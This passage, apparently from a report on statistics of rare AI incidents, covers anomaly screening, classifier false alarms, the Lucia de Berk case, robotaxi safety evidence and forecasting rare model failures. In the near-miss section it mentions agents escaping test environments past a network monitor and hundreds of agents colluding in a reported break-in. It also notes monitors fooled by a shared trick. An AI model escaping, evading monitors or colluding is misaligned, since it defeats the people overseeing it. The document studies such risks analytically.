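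4. Match the method to the purpose. For an odds ratio, use Firth's method or an explicit prior, with profile intervals. For predicted risks, use one of the repaired versions of Firth's method.
5. Refit with a different penalty and with fewer covariates. If the estimate changes a lot, report the range.
6. Publish the table without a regression if a predictor strongly affects which incidents get recorded, or if the interval is too wide to favour one decision over another.

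## Screening for anomalies without being misled by chance

Unlike a regression, which tests a question the analyst already has, screening looks for problems nobody has asked about yet. It checks many groups, months or conversations and flags the unusual ones. An automatic flag of this kind, called an anomaly flag, may mark a group or period with a high count, or a single conversation that a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) labeled harmful. When events are rare, both kinds of flag are often wrong. Some counts are high by chance because the analyst checks so many groups and periods, and many of a classifier's flags are false alarms because harmless conversations vastly outnumber harmful ones.

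### Chance clusters

Suppose a database covers 24 types of harm, and each type averages 0.5 incidents a month (an invented figure). Under the Poisson model, the probability that a given type has 3 or more incidents in a given month is

$$1-e^{-0.5}\left(1+0.5+\frac{0.5^2}{2}\right)=0.0144.$$

If 24 types of incident each average 0.5 incidents a month, about four of the year's 288 monthly counts will reach three by chance. Three is six times the average, so a newsletter that reported every "sixfold spike" would have about one story a quarter even if the underlying rates never changed.

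The mistake is to consider only the cell that stands out and ignore the others that could have stood out. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, gives a similar example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of 8 or more on any particular date is below 1%, but the chance that at least one date has 8 or more is over 93%.

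Balestracci (2008), in *Analyzing Rare Occurrences of Events*, describes 84 doctors who treated 2,973 patients. Thirteen treatments involved an undesirable incident. Eleven doctors had one incident each, and one doctor had two. If all the doctors had equal caseloads and equal risk, the probability that a particular doctor would have two or more of the 13 is only 1%. But the probability that 13 incidents involve 13 different doctors is

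$$\frac{84}{84}\times\frac{83}{84}\times\dots\times\frac{72}{84}=0.38,$$

so some doctor would have two or more about 62% of the time. The real caseloads were unequal (one doctor had 199 patients, against an average of 35), which makes a repeat even more likely. The record gives no reason to suspect the doctor with two.

### Control limits for small counts

Factories and hospitals use control charts, which plot a count over time and mark limits for unusual values. The traditional limits lie three standard deviations, or three sigma, above and below the average. If counts followed a bell curve, about 1 in 740 would exceed the upper limit by chance.

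For a cell that averages 0.5, the upper limit is $0.5+3\sqrt{0.5}=2.6$. The chart therefore flags any count of 3 or more, which happens 11 times as often as intended. The lower limit is −1.6, so no count can signal an improvement. If the average is below 0.09, a single incident triggers a flag. *Synthetic-Type Control Charts for Time-Between-Events Monitoring* lists the same faults: meaningless limits, extra false alarms and missed improvements. Balestracci's rule of thumb is that each doctor should have at least five expected incidents, which would take more than 1,100 patients each.

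Exact limits avoid the bell curve. *A Note On the Use of Fiducial Limits for Control Charts* (2012) points out that they are simply quantiles of the count's own distribution, which any statistical software can calculate. For an average of 0.5:

| Flag a cell at | Chance of a false flag | False flags a year in 288 cells | Chance of a flag in a given month if the rate has tripled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
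| 3 incidents | 1.4% | 4.1 | 19% |
| 4 incidents | 0.18% | 0.5 | 6.6% |
| 5 incidents | 0.017% | 0.05 | 1.9% |

The numbers of false flags in this table apply when incidents are independent. If incidents cluster so that the variance of their count is twice the mean, the negative binomial distribution gives about 14 false flags a year at a limit of 3 and about 3 a year at a limit of 5.

The last column shows the drawback of stricter limits. No choice of limit can make one small cell informative. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the example of a hospital with 7 patients, each with a 1.25% risk of a complication. The hospital would have no complications 92% of the time, and still 84% of the time if the odds doubled.

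Two other charts can help. The first plots the time between incidents. At 0.5 incidents a month, a gap of more than 9.2 months has a probability of only 1%, so a gap that long can signal an improvement or that people have stopped reporting. The second, the funnel plot, compares groups of different sizes using limits that narrow as the groups get larger. According to REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, an account of David Spiegelhalter's work on British hospitals, allowing for imperfect risk adjustment stops the funnel from narrowing indefinitely. Without that allowance, the chart would flag the largest hospitals, or the largest AI developers, for trivial differences.

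### Testing many cells at once

The simplest way to account for testing 288 cells is to divide the significance threshold by 288. With a threshold of 5%, a cell then needs a p-value below 0.00017 to be flagged, and the chance of any false flags in the whole year is at most 5%. This Bonferroni correction suits cases where a flag amounts to an accusation, but it is too strict for screening, where a few false leads do little harm.

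A screener can instead control the false discovery rate, the average share of flags that are false. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, has three steps:

1. Calculate a p-value for each of the $m$ cells and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank $k$ at which the p-value is no more than $kq/m$, where $q$ is the acceptable share of false flags.
3. Flag the $k$ cells with the smallest p-values.

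Suppose that in one year, one cell has 6 incidents, one has 5, four have 4 and six have 3. A three-sigma chart flags all 12 cells, while the Bonferroni correction flags only the top two. Under the Benjamini-Hochberg method with $q$ at 10%, the limit at rank 6 is $6\times0.1/288=0.0021$. A count of 4 has a p-value of 0.0018, which is below that limit. A count of 3 has a p-value of 0.014, far above the limit of 0.0042 at rank 12. The method therefore flags the six cells with at least 4 incidents.

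The number $m$ has to include every cell the analyst looked at. An analyst who also searches by company, country and week has tested thousands of cells, even if they report only the most striking table.

### Cumulative-sum charts

A modest rise that lasts for months may never produce a remarkable month. A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excesses. It starts at $S=0$, and after a month with $x$ incidents the new total is

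$$S_{\text{new}}=\max(0,\;S_{\text{old}}+x-k).$$

The chart raises an alarm when $S$ reaches a limit $h$. The best $k$ for detecting a rise from $\mu_0$ to $\mu_1$ is $(\mu_1-\mu_0)/\ln(\mu_1/\mu_0)$. For a harm that averages 0.5 incidents a month, $k=1$ is best for detecting a rise to about 1.75. If $h$ is 4 and four months have 2, 2, 1 and 3 incidents, $S$ goes to 1, 2, 2 and 4, so the chart raises an alarm although no single month had 4 incidents.

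If the rate stays at 0.5 incidents a month, this cumulative-sum chart raises a false alarm about once every 53 years. Flagging any month with 4 or more incidents raises one about every 48 years. But if the rate triples, the chart takes 8 months on average to detect the increase, and the monthly rule takes 15.

Hospitals use versions that allow for how ill each patient was. In *Severe head injury in children*, the total rises after each patient whose outcome is better explained by doubled odds of death than by the expected odds, and falls when the expected odds explain it better. The size of the change depends on how much better the explanation is. The total can't fall below zero, so a run of good results can't push it low enough to hide a later deterioration.

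Even if nothing changes, a chart that runs for long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so users set the limit according to how often they can tolerate one. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) gives the example of a hospital that accepts one false alarm every five years on average. Someone who used that setting on a separate chart for each of 24 types of harm would get about five false alarms a year.

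The baseline also has to be current. If better reporting increased the recorded rate from 0.5 to 0.75, with no change in harm, the chart above would raise an alarm about every 6 years instead of every 53. Across 24 types of harm, that would be nearly four alarms a year.

### Screening for drug side effects

Drug regulators have worked with similar records for decades. Doctors and patients report suspected side effects voluntarily, and nobody knows exactly how many people took each drug. Screeners therefore compare the number of reports that pair a drug with an effect, $O$, with the number expected if drugs and effects were unrelated:

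$$E=\frac{\text{reports of the drug}\times\text{reports of the effect}}{\text{all reports}}.$$

The same calculation works for AI incidents. In a hypothetical database of 1,000 incidents, 20 involve a certain product and 10 involve leaked medical records, so the expected number involving both is $20\times10/1000=0.2$. If 3 incidents actually involve both, the ratio of observed to expected is 15.

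When the expected count is this low, one or two extra reports can change the ratio enormously. A team led by Norén recommends shrinking it, which is a form of partial pooling. A simple version adds one half to both counts:

| Observed | Expected | Raw ratio | Shrunk ratio (95% interval) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 2.9 (0.2 to 9.2) |
| 3 | 0.2 | 15 | 5.0 (1.2 to 11.4) |
| 30 | 2 | 15 | 12.2 (8.3 to 16.9) |

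The single report would rank first by the raw ratio but last by the shrunk ratio, and a rule that flags only pairs whose whole interval is above 1 would not flag it.

A flag from this kind of screen justifies reading the three reports and looking for more. It doesn't show that the product leaks records more often than its competitors, because the calculation doesn't account for exposure. One well-publicised lawsuit could have prompted all three reports. The ratio can also hide a problem, because hundreds of complaints about something else would raise the expected number of leak reports and lower the ratio. The MIT AI Risk Initiative similarly advises treating patterns in its incident tracker as indicative and checking them with further analysis.

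### Lucia de Berk

A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven. Suspicion had begun with a cluster of incidents during her shifts. *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* (Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong, 2010) reports that the figures given to the court covered three wards and 1,734 shifts. De Berk worked 201 of those shifts, and 14 of the 27 incidents happened during them. About 3 would have been expected by chance. An expert witness put the probability of such a coincidence at 1 in 342 million.

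The witness had calculated a p-value for each ward and multiplied the three together. This makes anyone who changes jobs look suspicious: a nurse with a perfectly ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each of ten wards would get a product of about 1 in 1,000. Fisher's method corrects for the number of p-values. If the product of three is $P$, the combined p-value is

$$P\left[1-\ln P+\tfrac12(\ln P)^2\right],$$

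which here gives about 1 in 1.6 million. Gill, Fenton and Lagnado (2021), in *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases*, state that the method would have given 1 in 1,000, but that doesn't follow from the court's figures. Adding the wards together gives 1 in 3.8 million. The multiplication was a bad mistake, but correcting it leaves a number that would still have impressed a judge.

Assuming that every nurse has the same rate of incidents matters far more. Nurses differ in their shifts, their patients and how readily they call a doctor. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong let the rates follow an exponential distribution, which is the gamma-Poisson model with $\alpha=1$. If the average nurse would have $\mu$ incidents in the same number of shifts, the probability of $k$ or more is then

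$$\left(\frac{\mu}{1+\mu}\right)^k=\left(\frac{3.13}{4.13}\right)^{14}=0.021,$$

or 1 in 49. The exponential distribution is an assumption, and a generous one, since it implies that in two thirds of pairs one nurse has at least twice the other's rate. With half as much spread, the probability would be about 1 in 700. But either figure would apply to many innocent nurses in a country with tens of thousands of them.

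The counts themselves were also unreliable, and no formula can correct a count that depends on the suspicion it is supposed to test. Hospital staff compiled them quickly, partly from memory, when some already believed de Berk was a killer. Investigators discarded incidents outside de Berk's shifts. Several medical experts classified deaths as suspicious explicitly because de Berk had been present, and one incident no longer counted once it turned out to have happened during de Berk's holiday. The expert had also assumed that the children's ward had an unusual number of incidents that year, but the ward had had even more two years earlier, when it had a different name.

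De Berk was acquitted in 2010, after new medical evidence undermined the claim of poisoning. Green and colleagues, who wrote the Royal Statistical Society's 2022 guidance with such cases in mind, stress that a p-value of one in a million does not mean a one-in-a-million chance of innocence. Suppose 1 nurse in 5 million murders patients, and a cluster is a million times more probable if the nurse is a murderer. The probability that a nurse with such a cluster is a murderer is then only about 1 in 6. A cluster can also have a cause other than murder or luck. An apparent rise in deaths on an English neonatal ward aroused suspicion until a statistician identified when the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised the date as the day the ward changed its supplier of milk formula.

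Green and colleagues accept that clusters can have some value as evidence. The British doctor Harold Shipman did murder patients, and statistical monitoring might have raised the alarm years earlier. But the case against him rested on altered wills, falsified medical records and evidence of lethal doses of sedatives. The guidance recommends that investigators use a panel independent of both the suspect and the employer, measure the effect of other possible causes, and report the size of an effect along with its p-value. It also recommends blinding, so that a pathologist judges whether a death is suspicious without knowing who was on duty. Reviewers of AI incidents could easily do the same by deciding whether a case counts as loss of control before they learn which company built the system.

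### When a classifier flags a conversation

Companies also use classifiers to search for rare harms in millions of conversations. A classifier's sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones it leaves alone. Suppose 0.15% of conversations are harmful, the sensitivity is 90% and the specificity is 99%. In 100,000 conversations, one would expect:

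| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 flags, or 12%, are correct. The classifier is wrong about just 1% of harmless conversations, but there are 666 of those for every harmful one. If $\pi$ is the base rate of harm, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, the share of flags that are correct is

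$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)(1-c)}.$$

Perfect sensitivity would raise this share only to 13%, while 99.9% specificity would raise it to 57%. In *Small hallucinations, big problems*, Kucharski applies the same reasoning to a language model that searches the news for an event with a 1-in-1,000 daily chance of happening. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, ten out of eleven alarms are false.

### Correcting the flagged share

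An analyst who wants to know how common a harm is, rather than which conversations contain it, can correct for the classifier's errors. If the classifier flags a share $q$ of all conversations, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of the true share is

$$\hat\pi=\frac{q+c-1}{s+c-1}.$$

In the example, $q$ is 1.13%, and the formula returns the true share of 0.15%, but only because the specificity is known exactly. If the specificity were 98.9% instead of 99%, the same flagged share would give an estimate of about 0.04%. If it were slightly below 98.87%, the estimate would be negative. Sensitivity matters much less, since reducing it from 90% to 80% raises the estimate only from 0.15% to 0.17%.

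Few validation studies can measure specificity that precisely. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 5 of 500 conversations that human reviewers found harmless. The exact 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true share of harmful conversations could be anything from zero to 0.9%. Measuring the false-alarm rate to within a tenth of a percentage point would take about 38,000 harmless conversations. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) includes this uncertainty in its final interval by recalculating its estimates 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the sensitivity and specificity.

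The correction works well for common conditions. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) reports that a classifier flagged 26.1% of a collection of add-ons for AI agents as having security vulnerabilities, and the correction raised this only to 26.5%. For rarer conditions, it can change the estimate substantially. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model found signs of substance misuse in 12.8% of UK police incident logs. An adjustment based on human review reduced this to 5.0% (95% interval 3.7% to 6.5%).

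If a classifier flags nothing, no correction can recover the harms it missed. In that case $q$ is zero, and the formula gives zero or less. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports that an AI judge found no defects in a batch of conversations with transaction agents, but human reviewers confirmed 23.

One remedy is to narrow the search first. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for harm to pregnant women in police crash reports, where about one report in a thousand is a case. It applies the correction only to reports that pass an initial screen, 78% of which are genuine. In that group, an error of a tenth of a percentage point in the specificity hardly matters. The cases the screen misses still need a separate estimate.

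Another remedy is to keep checking a random sample. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. If the true share is 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would make about half of all detections wrong. They measure error rates on items drawn in the same way as the main sample, and correct the estimate for these errors once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share.

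### Two AI developers' estimates

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and acknowledges that false alarms are a problem for this estimate. It compares its detection system to a test for a rare disease and says it must tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. But it does not publish a sensitivity or specificity for the estimate, or say whether it corrected for false alarms. If 0.15% is the raw share of users flagged, false alarms could account for all of it even at a specificity of 99.85%.

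Anthropic's researchers have published more about their methods. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". It rated about 1,100 conversations, or 0.076% of the 1.5 million, as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

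In a sample this large, chance alone gives a 95% interval of only about 0.072% to 0.081%. The classifier's errors matter much more. To validate the classifier, a human rated 50 conversations on seven scales, using a sample that deliberately over-represented severe cases. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of the human's, and the first screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations.

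These checks are reassuring about gross errors, but they can't confirm the 0.076% estimate. A model that rated a "moderate" conversation as "severe" would count as agreeing, although the estimate depends on the boundary between those two ratings. Fifty conversations are also too few to measure the false-alarm rate. Even if none of them was severe and the model had marked none as severe, the upper limit on the rate would be about 6%. The first screen helps by removing many conversations that could cause false alarms. But if it removed 90% of all conversations (an assumed figure), a false-alarm rate of 0.76% among the rest could still produce the whole estimate.

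The comparison between topics is more reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1% on software development. If false alarms were equally common in both, they could account for less than 1 percentage point of the 8%. False alarms are probably more common in personal conversations, where the ratings require more judgement, but they would have to be many times more common to explain the gap.

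Where privacy rules allow it, reading a random sample of the flagged conversations would improve the estimate with little effort. For example, if reviewers confirmed 120 of 200 "severe" ratings, about 60% of the 0.076% would be correct, or 0.046%. This calculation doesn't require knowing the model's specificity, but it omits severe conversations that the model missed, which would still have to be added.

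### Following up a flag with fresh data

The data that produced a flag can't also confirm it, because the analyst chose that category for its high count. Suppose a type of harm that averages 0.5 incidents a month has just had 3. Before looking at further data, the analyst can write down a rule, such as investigating publicly only if the next three months bring at least 5 incidents under the same definition. If the spike was chance, the expected number is 1.5, and the probability of 5 or more is 1.9%. If the rate really has risen sixfold, the expected number is 9 and the probability is 95%. With about four chance spikes a year, this rule would lead to a public investigation of one roughly every 13 years.

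The rule is less reliable at finding smaller changes. It detects a tripled rate only 47% of the time. Counting the original 3 incidents towards the total would raise that percentage, but it would also let through far more chance spikes, because every flagged cell would start with 3 of the 5 incidents required.

Waiting three months is reasonable for a rise in embarrassing chatbot replies, but not for a possible run of deaths. In urgent cases the fresh evidence can come from elsewhere, such as company logs, hospital records or a controlled test of the suspected fault. Someone should also read the flagged cases immediately, to check for duplicates, a shared cause or a change in how reports arrive. A temporary safeguard may be worth having even if the flag is probably false, as long as it causes little disruption and the suspected harm is serious.

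A second check on flagged conversations is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If another test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity examined the 1,134 flags in the earlier example, it would keep about 122 harmful conversations and 10 harmless ones, so 92% of the remaining flags would be correct. Running the same model again would help much less, because it would tend to misclassify the same conversations. When Pinterest's measured share jumps, Dobi and colleagues relabel the same items and send the most influential ones to human experts before accepting that anything has changed.

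## What the absence of a catastrophe can show

Screening needs at least a few events, and the disasters that worry people most, such as an AI system helping someone start a pandemic, have not happened so far. Their absence is some evidence of safety, but it is weak evidence when the feared event is very rare. Ten years will pass without a disaster 90% of the time if one strikes every 100 years on average, and 99.9% of the time if one strikes every 10,000 years. Ten years without a disaster are therefore only about 1.1 times as likely at the lower rate as at the higher one.

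### Driving to safety

The best-known calculation of how long a clean record has to be is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report on self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock. It uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Covering that distance would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show the same for the injury rate.

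Those 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 400 years. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers would take about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before putting them on sale.

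Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost the whole distance, though as a commercial service and not as a test before release. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports two fatal crashes in about the first 127 million miles, neither of them directly Waymo's fault. According to AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)*, in one crash a reckless driver hit a line of stationary cars that included a Waymo, and in the other a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian, after which a third vehicle killed the motorcyclist.

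Whether this is better or worse than human driving depends on the counting rule:

| Counting rule | Deaths | Per 100 million miles |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every fatal crash that involved a Waymo | 2 | 1.6 |
| An equal share for each vehicle involved | 0.48 | 0.4 |
| Only deaths that a Waymo caused | 0 | 0 |

American drivers average about 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles. The top row is unfair to Waymo because the national rate counts a seven-car crash once, but this rule would count it once for each fleet involved. The bottom row is unfair to human drivers unless their rate also leaves out deaths they did not cause. The middle row is the fairest and shows Waymo as about three times safer, but AGI Friday calls that comparison almost meaningless with so little data. With two events, the exact 95% interval for the top row runs from 0.2 to 5.7.

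The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* puts Waymo's rate of serious-injury crashes at about a tenth of the human rate. Waymo's latest figures imply about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death where human drivers would have had 58. Even the upper limit for a count of 3 is 15% of the human figure. Zipper's strongest evidence concerns deaths, so the two articles disagree less than their titles suggest. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths alone. Phil Koopman, an engineer whom Zipper interviewed, estimates that a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles, seven times the current total.

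The benchmark is also uncertain. Waymo has driven mostly on city streets with speed limits of 35 mph or less, while the national rate includes fast roads. The national rate also includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile. Leaving out motorcyclists would lower the human rate and so increase the distance a company has to drive.

### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades earlier. Regulators want catastrophic failures of an aircraft's flight controls to happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or 340,000 years of testing a single system.

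Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record promises to someone who has no other evidence. With a flat prior on the failure rate, a system that has run for a time $E$ without failing will run for a further time $s$ without failing with probability

$$\frac{E}{E+s}.$$

The chance that a clean record lasts as long again is one half. To be 99% sure that the next million agent runs will be clean, a company would first need 99 million clean runs.

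Engineers often hope to avoid such long tests by combining several less reliable parts. Butler and Finelli (1993) objected in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that multiplying the parts' failure rates works only if the parts fail independently, and that checking for independence takes as much testing as the original claim. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 dangerous action in 1,000. Multiplying the rates suggests that both miss 1 in a million. But if 1 dangerous action in 10,000 uses a trick that fools both monitors, the combined rate is at least 100 times higher, and a test of a few thousand dangerous actions would probably not reveal it.

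### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few engineers have no evidence except the test record. They also know how they built the system and how similar systems have performed. A Bayesian analysis can use this knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, and when the count is zero, arbitrary details of that distribution can decide the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, develop a method that asks for much less:

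1. The assessor states a partial belief. For example, there is a 90% chance ($\theta$) that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal $\varepsilon$. The assessor also sets a floor below which no rate is possible, because tyres and engines sometimes fail.
2. The assessor chooses a claim to test, such as that the rate is no higher than the human rate $p$.
3. Of all the priors that fit the stated belief, the method finds the one that leaves the claim with the least support after the data. If nobody has died, this prior puts the whole 90% exactly at $\varepsilon$, the least impressive rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above $p$, because a car that barely fails the requirement is the most likely of the unsafe cars to produce a clean record.
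4. Bayes' theorem then gives the lowest confidence in the claim that is consistent with the stated belief.

After $n$ miles without a death, that confidence is

$$c=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

When the rates are tiny, the distance needed to reach confidence $c$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{c}{1-c}\times\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right].$$

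Zhao and colleagues set $p$ at the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\varepsilon$ at a hundredth of it. For 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the cars meet the goal | Death-free miles needed |
|---:|---:|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts at 50% has to see almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. Starting at 90% reduces that distance by 200 million miles, so the 90% needs to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how many similar systems that passed similar checks later proved free of dangerous faults. They mean simple safety mechanisms, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, replies that the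 safety monitors in today's cars are far from perfect. For language models, there is no long history of similar systems.

With the same 90% belief, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. This is because the worst-case prior now puts the 90% at the floor, which Zhao and colleagues set at one death in $10^{15}$ miles, and a car that safe would almost never have killed anyone. If the floor were one in $10^{12}$, the distance would be 0.9 billion miles. No data could distinguish these floors, so after a death the method is conservative but rather arbitrary.

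The worst-case prior also depends on the question. After a billion death-free miles, the worst-case prior for the claim "no more dangerous than a human" implies an expected death rate equal to the goal. The worst-case prior for the expected rate itself implies a rate 36% higher. Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst case for one question to answer another produces optimistic errors.

Popov's main objection is that all these calculations use one rate for every mile, although accidents are more likely in some conditions than in others. In an invented example, a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, but only 1% of them in snow. The 95% upper limit on the death rate in snow is 109 per 100 million miles. If the company then expands to a place where 10% of miles are snowy, driving in snow could add as much as 11 deaths per 100 million miles to the overall rate, ten times the human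 average. Popov's alternative estimates a rate for each condition and treats the mix of conditions as uncertain. Its forecast can become more pessimistic after a clean record, for instance if the assessor learns from those miles that difficult conditions are more common than assumed.

### When one event outweighs the rest

So far every catastrophe has counted as one event. But disasters differ in size, and for some kinds of harm the largest few account for most of the damage. A common model is the power law, in which the probability that an event is larger than $x$ times the minimum size is

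$$P(X>x)=x^{-\alpha}.$$

The smaller $\alpha$ is, the heavier the tail. If $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the mean is infinite unless some physical limit, such as the size of the population, caps the possible values.

Suppose the harm from AI incidents followed a power law with $\alpha=1.1$ (an invented figure). The true mean would be 11 times the minimum. Events more than 1,000 times the minimum would make up only 1 in 2,000 incidents but contribute half of the mean. A database with 362 incidents, as many as the AI Incident Database recorded for 2025, would have an 83% chance of containing no event that large. Its average would then usually be less than half the true mean, and the data would show no sign of the error.

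The worst incident so far is also a poor guide to how bad future incidents could be. If conditions stay the same, the next 362 incidents have a 50% chance of including one worse than all the previous 362. With $\alpha=1.1$, a new record has a 47% chance of being more than twice as large as the old one and an 8% chance of being more than ten times as large.

The record of wars shows how hard it is to recognise a real change in such data. Clauset (2018), in *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars*, studied 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The estimated $\alpha$ for the larger ones was about 0.53, a very heavy tail. Of the 24 largest wars, 19 began by 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 began in the following 64 years, or one every 12.8 years. If large wars start independently at a constant rate, a split at least this favourable to the later period has a probability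 of about 10%, so it is not strong evidence that the world became more peaceful. The 10% figure also overstates how unusual the quiet period is, because people chose its starting date after seeing the Second World War.

Clauset simulated histories in which the risk of war never changed and found that long violent periods and long quiet ones were both common. The quiet period since the Second World War would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically significant evidence of a change. The true rate of large wars may well have halved, but a halving is very hard to detect with so few wars.

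Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) interpreted much the same record differently in *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels*. They modelled the whole distribution of battle deaths, not just its tail, and found evidence that wars became less deadly, most probably around 1950. Using all the wars gives their test more power, but it also means that much of the evidence comes from smaller wars. A fall in the size of a typical war does not guarantee a similar fall in the risk of a catastrophic one, so their result should probably carry more weight in planning for ordinary conflicts than in assessing the risk of a third world war.

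### Near misses

One way to learn about a disaster that hasn't happened is to count near misses, the events that could have led to it. The estimated rate of catastrophe is the rate of near misses multiplied by the probability that a near miss becomes a catastrophe. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long used this approach, estimating how likely each serious malfunction at a power station was to end in damage to the reactor core.

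In an invented example, a company's agents break out of their test environment 12 times a year. Engineers think that 1 in 10 of these agents would get past the network monitor, and that 1 in 50 of those would do catastrophic damage. The estimated rate is

$$12\times\frac1{10}\times\frac1{50}=0.024\text{ a year},$$

or one catastrophe every 42 years. The count of 12 is the most reliable part of this, with an exact interval from 6 to 21. If the only evidence for the 1 in 50 is a set of 20 trials with no catastrophic damage, its 95% upper limit is 14%, and the catastrophe could come every 6 years.

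The result depends on the assumption that a catastrophe would follow a path the analyst has listed, and that the conditional probabilities would still be accurate when it happened. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents cooperated through a shared message board. Multiplying each agent's separate chance of joining the attack would have made this look practically impossible.

Unlisted paths are a problem for cars too. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about crashes that people cause, but a collection of human crashes can't include mistakes that only a computer would make. Zipper describes a 2023 crash in which another car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise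 robotaxi. The robotaxi dragged the person 20 feet, when most human drivers would have stopped.

The ratio of near misses to disasters can also change. One researcher suggested to Zipper that robotaxi passengers may be less likely to wear seat belts, in which case a crash of a given force would kill more often. Companies can also reduce the number of near misses without reducing the danger. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety claims on the falling number of times human drivers take over from self-driving cars, although they find the trend useful for planning.

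### Extrapolating from the worst test results

A language model may behave well in thousands of tests and still do something dangerous once in a billion requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from a much smaller set of queries. They estimate the probability that each query produces the harmful behaviour, rather than recording only whether the model failed. Most of these probabilities are far too small for an ordinary test to reveal a failure, but the largest ones indicate the shape of the distribution's tail.

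They convert each probability to a score,

$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p).$$

Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above a high threshold falls roughly linearly as the threshold rises. The researchers fit a line to the highest scores and extend it. If the line's slope is $-a$, multiplying the number of queries by $m$ should raise the highest score by about $(\ln m)/a$.

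Suppose the worst of 1,000 test queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing instructions for a weapon, and the slope is $-4$ (both figures are invented). The forecast for the worst of a million queries is then about 9%. With a slope of $-5$ the forecast is 3%, and with $-3$ it is 25%. An analyst who fits the line to about ten points could easily get the slope wrong by 1.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power, forecasting risks for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had used. For misuse, 86% of their forecasts of the worst query's risk were within a factor of ten of the measured value. That is impressive for such a long extrapolation, though a factor of ten may separate an acceptable risk from an unacceptable one.

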